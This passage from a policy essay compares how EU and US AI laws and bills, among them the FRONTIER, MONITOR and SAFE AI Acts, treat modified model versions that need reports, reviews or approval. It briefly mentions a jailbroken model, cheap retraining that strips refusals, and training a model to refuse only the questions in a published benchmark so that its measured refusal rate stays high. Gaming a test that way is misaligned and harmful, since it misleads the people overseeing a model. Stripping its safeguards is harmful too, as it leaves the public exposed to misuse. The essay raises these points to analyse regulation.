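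*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) confirms that the duty to report would apply to all frontier developers. Each day of violation could cost up to $1 million, so it matters whether the outsider counts as a frontier developer. The bill counts compute from the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning, so his altered copy is above the threshold. If "trained" includes his weekend of retraining, he might have to file a federal report on that copy. The better reading is surely that a frontier developer must have used the compute itself, but unlike California's law, the bill doesn't make this clear.

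Several other provisions bear on less restricted versions:

- Giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it is not a deployment, so a developer could send a helpful-only copy to government testers without publishing a report.
- A developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons can send the report to the under secretary and delay publishing it. Project Glasswing might have qualified if its partners were under such obligations.
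- Large developers would have to send the under secretary regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which would reach versions that no customer ever sees.

Whether a change needs a risk assessment depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk. The bill excludes risks from information that people can find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic's main defence in June, that weaker AI models could produce the same answers as the jailbroken Fable 5, would not fit this exclusion. The company might do better under another part of the definition, which covers only weapons assistance "that is not publicly available".

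Under the July bill, a very large developer would hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety framework, governance and handling of risks, with a report at least every six months. The assessor would judge the company across all its models, and the bill has no procedure for approving individual versions. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power is similarly broad. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the secretary could halt or limit a developer's AI work when its conduct poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".

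The definitions may change. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would let states keep stronger laws. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text had not been released. Under such a bill, a state could also keep a stricter definition of a modified model, so a developer might have to report a version to California that federal officials did not consider new.

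### Bills that require a review before release

Whether approval of one version of a model covers another becomes a pressing question when a government can refuse approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals and finds that all three would let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, goes furthest towards licensing because it would require advanced models to be approved before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They do not say whether a second version of an approved model would need its own approval.

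Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed by early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Because it ties testing to deployment, the draft seems to handle different versions of a model better than MONITOR does. A helpful-only copy that only employees use would presumably need testing too. The sponsors also want emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An official using that authority would face the same question Lutnick faced in June, whether stopping the dangerous version meant stopping the filtered one.

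The American AI Security Act, a less prominent bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to answering the question. It would require a developer to give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first release and again before deployment after substantial modifications. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that each review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer could generally deploy only after following the agency's recommendations, though it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Approval of the first version would therefore cover later ones until a modification was substantial. If every filter change counted as substantial, a developer that changes its filters every few weeks would constantly be waiting for reviews.

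If Congress passed a licensing law that required approval of "a model", and officials took that to mean the weights, a developer could get approval for the filtered version and then switch off the filter without new approval. If officials instead required approval for each set of safeguards, a developer might have to wait for approval before making even an urgent repair to a filter.

Congress might try to avoid both results by having officials approve the least restricted version, with stricter versions approved automatically. This would work if capability were the only concern, because a filter can't add any, but a stricter version may also reach more people. Officials might approve Mythos 5 because its users will be 200 vetted organisations, which wouldn't justify releasing Fable 5 to the public, since its filter may not block everything it should. An approval would therefore have to specify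 the customers as well as the safeguards. It could then cover any version that had at least the same safeguards and went to no wider a group.

### The example under each law

| Law or bill | Developer switches off the filter | Developer retrains with 0.1% of the compute | Outsider retrains a downloaded copy with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act, guidelines and Code | Same model; signatory reassesses first if its risk justification no longer holds | Same model; same duty to reassess | Outsider does not become a provider |
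| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Derivative; developer owes reasonable care | Derivative; developer owes reasonable care | Derivative; original developer owes reasonable care |
| SB 53, and probably the RAISE Act | New report if the developer's own criteria require it | New report if the developer's own criteria require it | No report |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | New report if the change calls for a risk assessment | Unclear until officials write criteria | Probably no report; developer reports when it publishes the weights |
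| American AI Security Act | Second review if the modification is substantial | Second review if the modification is substantial | Depends on who counts as a developer |
| MONITOR Act | Depends on whether approval attaches to the model or the version | Depends on whether approval attaches to the model or the version | Depends on whether sharing the copy counts as a release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Tested first, if a new version is a new deployment | Tested first, if a new version is a new deployment | Depends on who counts as a developer |

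None of the laws in force, including the EU's, requires the outsider in the last column to do anything about the model he has altered. He may have other duties if he builds a high-risk system with it, and criminal law still applies to what he does with it.

### Compute or safety as the test

Critics of compute thresholds can point to that column. Switching off a filter takes no training compute, so it falls below any threshold above zero. Retraining a model to refuse less takes so little that a newspaper has done it in under ten minutes. But a company that uses 40% of the original training compute to teach a model Icelandic and Finnish becomes a provider under the Commission's guidelines, even though that training probably doesn't make the model more dangerous.

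Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. He was discussing which models a law should cover, but a cheap modification falls outside such a law for the same reason as a cheap model. The July FRONTIER Act would make this gap hard to close, because the under secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. If training methods improved so much that a dangerous model needed only 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

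The alternative is to treat a model as new, or at least reassess it, when its risk has changed. The EU already applies such a test to high-risk systems, and the Code of Practice includes one in its rule on updating Model Reports. The FRONTIER Act's definition also depends on whether a change makes a risk assessment necessary.

A test of whether a change has made a model more dangerous is much harder to apply than a compute threshold. A developer knows how many operations it has used, but it may have to do most of a risk assessment to learn whether the test requires one. Even a simple measure such as the refusal rate can mislead. A developer that stops its model from refusing chemistry homework lowers the rate without making the model more dangerous. Someone could also keep the measured rate high by training a model to refuse only the questions in a published benchmark.

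A safety test would also catch harmless tuning, because ordinary retraining can weaken refusals by accident. Suppose people publish 10,000 altered copies of an open model, 200 of which were made to remove its safeguards. A test that flags 95% of those 200 and 10% of the harmless copies would flag 190 dangerous copies and 980 harmless ones. More than four in five of those who then had to file a report would be publishers of harmless copies, such as hospitals, translators and students. Many of them would probably stop publishing, and the people with dangerous copies would be the least likely to file.

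That is a good reason not to require a safety test from every outsider who changes a model. It is a much weaker reason to exempt the company that built the model, which makes only a few versions, already has the tests and usually knows why it is making a change. When Anthropic switches off a cyber classifier for a customer, anyone can see without subtle measurement that the hacking risk may be different.

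So a law could reasonably use compute to decide which company is responsible for a model, and a change in risk to decide when that company must assess it again. The EU's guidelines and the Code together do roughly this. The weak point is that an outsider who modifies a model using little compute isn't responsible for it under the compute test and isn't bound by the Code.

The July FRONTIER Act would move some of the work earlier, when someone can still do it. The bill treats publishing weights as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to report its risk assessments by the time of release. If officials required those assessments to cover what someone outside the company could make of the model with a modest budget, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss, they would have less need to classify that person's modified copy afterwards. This would not address models already available for download.
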